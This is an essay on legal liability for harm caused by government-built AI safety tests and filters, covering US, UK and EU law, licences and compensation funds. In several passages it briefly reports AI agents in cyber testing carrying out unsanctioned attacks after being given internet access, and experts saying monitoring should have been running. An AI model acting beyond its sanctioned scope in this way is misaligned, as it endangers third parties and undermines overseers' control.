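The Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't generally cover the negligence of independent contractors, so someone harmed by a tool the government bought would normally sue the company that made it. That company may have its own defence.

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. Its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

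1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment matched them.
3. The contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The reasoning was that choosing a military design is a discretionary function, and that contractors facing lawsuits would pass the cost back to the government through higher prices.

A company that wrote a filter for the NSA to a detailed specification could try the government contractor defence from Boyle v. United Technologies. The defence would be more likely to succeed if the filter protected military systems, because lower courts disagree about whether Boyle covers civilian products. It wouldn't excuse a programming error that departed from the specification, and it would be weak if officials had approved the company's own design without examining it.

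If the defence succeeds, the victim may receive no compensation. The government can argue that the design was within its discretion, while the contractor can argue that the government was responsible for it. A contract can prevent this by requiring the contractor to carry insurance and give up the defence, but the government would pay more for the tool.

The liability gap is smaller when developers hire private contractors. Anthropic traced its own four cybersecurity incidents to evaluations built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration connected the model to the internet. An injured third party could sue both companies and leave them to settle how to divide the damages.

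### Why obeying the rules is seldom enough

An American company usually can't defeat a product liability claim just by showing that it met a government standard, because courts treat most standards as minimums. In most states, compliance is evidence that the product was reasonably safe, but the jury can still decide that it wasn't. Boeing paid the families of people killed in the 737 MAX crashes even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

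Some state legislatures have given compliance more weight in court, for example by having courts presume that a product wasn't defective if it met federal rules. The Ohio bill favouring verified AI developers takes a similar approach.

Federal law can also displace a state-law claim altogether, which lawyers call preemption. Geier v. American Honda (2000) concerned a driver who sued after crashing a 1987 Honda that had no airbag. Federal rules let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic protection, and phased in the requirement. The Supreme Court blocked the claim by five votes to four because the transport department had wanted a mix of devices, and a state rule requiring airbags in every such car would have defeated that plan.

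Nine years later, Wyeth v. Levine reached the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but didn't forbid the method. The Court upheld a jury award of more than $6 million because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency to approve the change.

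An AI law could lead to either result. If regulators set a minimum biology test and a developer could easily have done more, Wyeth suggests that a lawsuit could proceed. If regulators wanted developers to try different filters, Geier might block a claim that a developer should have chosen a particular one. Congress can also settle the matter expressly, as it did for some medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the wording of that law barred most claims that a device was unsafe if the FDA had specifically approved it.

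A developer ordered to install a government filter unchanged would have a much better argument than Wyeth had, because it couldn't have fixed the flaw without breaking the law. American law is most likely to leave victims with no one to sue in this situation, since the government's choice of filter would probably be a discretionary function too.

### When a British public body owes a duty

Britain has no general equivalent of the discretionary function exception. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows people to sue government departments for negligence. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so a claimant would sue that department.

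In recent cases, the Supreme Court has distinguished between making someone worse off and failing to protect them. In Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire (2018), police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer in a busy street and knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by. They owed her a duty of care, as any private person would have, because their own actions had injured her and they could have foreseen the injury.

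By contrast, the Court rejected a widow's claim against the police in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police (2024). A driver had skidded on black ice, called for help and tried to warn other motorists. The police came, put up a warning sign, then took it down and left with the ice still there. Soon afterwards another crash killed two people. The police weren't liable because they had left the road no more dangerous than they found it. They might have owed a duty if they had known, or should have known, that they were stopping someone else from protecting drivers, but the widow hadn't shown that.

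AISI's agents would fall under Robinson. AISI started them, gave them internet access and set their goal, so someone whose computer the agents damaged could argue that AISI caused the harm. The dispute would then be about whether the harm was foreseeable and whether AISI took reasonable care.

Experts have already given both parties arguments about whether the testing was careful enough. AISI said its settings had been common practice among frontier testers, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. But Hobbhahn thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring." *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster,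 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's current technology chief, said detecting a problem afterwards wouldn't be enough. Following common practice helps a defendant in an English court, but a judge can find that the whole profession was careless.

The defence that the harm was unforeseeable would be stronger for July's incident than for any later one. AISI said it hadn't anticipated behaviour this severe. It has since published its own account of the incident, and in September it reported that in simulations a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind more often than its predecessors. Any tester who now gives a strong model open internet access will struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

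A claim against AISI for passing a dangerous model looks more like Tindall, since AISI wouldn't have made the model any worse. The claim would be stronger if AISI had told particular people that they could rely on its verdict, or had persuaded a developer to drop its own checks. A 1998 Court of Appeal decision gives such claims some support. It held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. But the flight required that inspector's approval, whereas AISI doesn't certify models and a developer can release one without its consent. The comparison would be much closer if Parliament made AISI's approval compulsory.

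An American harmed by a British government test would probably have to sue in Britain. US law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits, except over some injuries that happen in the United States. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad.

### The EU's new product liability rules

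An injured person who claims compensation under product liability has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The EU has rewritten its liability rules in the new Product Liability Directive. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to the law firm CMS. Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law* explains that the directive extends the definition of a product to software and AI, and applies only to products that go on the market after that date. A model already on sale by then is therefore outside the new rules unless its maker changes it substantially.

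The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover a company's lost profits. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses. They can make the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the victim suffered. If a court treated a compulsory biology test as such a requirement, a developer that skipped it might face a fine and also claims that victims could prove more easily.

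Free open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The exemption would normally cover a public body that gives away a test harness. But a company that builds free code into something it sells is responsible for defects in that code. If a dating app included the EU's age-verification code and a flaw in that code destroyed users' files, the users could claim against the company that supplied the app, but would have little chance against the volunteers or officials who wrote the code.

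Manufacturers also have a compliance defence, which is narrower than it sounds. They escape liability if the defect is *due to* compliance with legal requirements. Compare three hypothetical EU laws on filters for dangerous requests:

| What the law requires | What the developer installs | Does the defence apply to a flaw in the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Block 95% of a set of dangerous requests | Its own filter | No, because the developer chose the design |
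| Use any filter on an approved list | The government's free filter | Probably not, because it could have picked another |
| Install the government's filter unchanged | The government's filter | Probably, because obeying the law put the flaw in the product |

In the last case, the victims would have to seek compensation from the public body. If that body was an EU institution, they would need to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, which is much harder than proving that a product was defective.

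The directive also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can limit it. Government tools could help victims against this defence, because once a public institute has published a way to find a dangerous ability, a developer can hardly argue that finding it was impossible.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to physical products supplied to consumers, as Pinsent Masons points out, so harm from a downloaded model usually falls outside it. The Law Commission proposes to include software and AI systems in its *Product liability* consultation, which is open until January 14, 2027. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government has separately promised to consult on who should pay for such breaches. Neither proposal is law yet, and neither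 would necessarily make AISI a manufacturer.

### What "no warranty" means

Inspect's MIT licence, like most open-source licences, offers the software "as is" and disclaims liability for any damage it causes. The disclaimer mainly affects people who take the software under that licence. If a bug in Inspect gave METR a wrong score and METR had to repeat $100,000 worth of tests, METR would be unlikely to recover the money from AISI. Without such a clause, few people would give code away, since they would earn nothing from it and might have to pay for every user's mistakes.

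The clause doesn't bind people who never accepted Inspect's licence, so AISI couldn't use it against a third party whose files an agent deleted. It also doesn't protect a developer that builds the free code into a product, because the developer's customers have no agreement with AISI.

The law limits how far a contract can exclude liability, even between the parties to it. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it counts government departments as businesses for this purpose. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to avoid liability under the EU directive.

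Anyone who relies on a free government tool therefore has to check it. A developer could reasonably use Inspect for a release decision, but it should confirm the important results another way, because a court would probably ask why the developer trusted the score.

### Who ends up paying

When a safety test is optional, a developer whose model injures someone remains liable, whoever wrote the test, unless a legislature has made passing it a defence. California considered something close to such a defence and dropped it. Critics can argue that government-built tools move the cost of accidents from AI firms to taxpayers, but for optional tests this is mostly wrong.

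When the government requires developers to use a component it built, taxpayers pay for the harm it causes only if the state has agreed to be sued. Critics who assume taxpayers will pay are therefore too optimistic. Suppose a flaw in a filter leads to $200 million in injuries. If the developer wrote the filter, it could owe the full amount. If the government wrote it and ordered everyone to use it, the developer might escape liability because it had no choice, and the government because it is immune. The victims would then bear the whole loss.

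Making a passed test a defence would also give developers less reason to do more than the test requires. An extra safeguard might cost $4 million and remove a 2% chance of a $500 million accident. It would save $10 million on average, so a developer liable for the accident should buy it. If passing the state's test protects the developer from lawsuits, it would spend $4 million on the safeguard and save nothing.

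A law can prevent this by stating that passing a test is evidence of care but never a complete defence. Developers would object that they had done everything the government asked. That objection is fair if the government required a component they couldn't change, but weak if it required a test, because a developer that passes can still fix other dangers it knows about.

#### Funds and insurance

A compensation fund pays victims without making them prove who was at fault. The United States set one up for vaccine injuries in the late 1980s, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The government finances the fund by taxing each dose 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. People must apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer, and Congress barred most claims over a vaccine's design. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion.

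A fund can also leave people with very little. A separate federal programme covers COVID-19 vaccines, whose makers have broad immunity. By mid-2025 it had paid only a few dozen of roughly 14,000 claims. A legislature that takes away the right to sue should therefore set the fund's financing, deadlines and standard of proof in the same law.

Private insurance works best for accidents that are frequent enough to price. In 1976, insurers refused to cover manufacturers of a swine flu vaccine, and the manufacturers wouldn't supply it without insurance. Congress let people sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, stopped after reports of a rare nerve disorder, and eventually paid out around $90 million. Taxpayers took on the risk, but openly, and injured people had someone to claim against.

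American nuclear power combines private insurance with a shared industry pool. Each reactor's owner must buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the owners contribute to the pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Above that, Congress would have to decide what to do. Frontier developers could join a similar pool. Because there are so few of them, each would have a large stake in its rivals' safety, which might encourage them to report dangerous shortcuts. But one firm's accident could also bankrupt a smaller member.

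Compensating strangers harmed by government testing would cost less. If AISI had a 1% chance each year of causing £10 million of damage, the average cost would be £100,000 a year, about 0.15% of its £66 million budget. The government could promise to pay such claims wherever the victim lives, without requiring proof of negligence. The real risk might be many times higher than in this invented example, but if ministers found the promise too expensive, that would be a good reason not to run the test.

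If a government builds a safety component and requires firms to use it, the legislature could let victims sue the state as if it were the manufacturer. The AI developer would still be liable for installing the component badly or hiding a flaw it had found. The finance ministry would then have its own reason to ask how well the component worked before the law required it.
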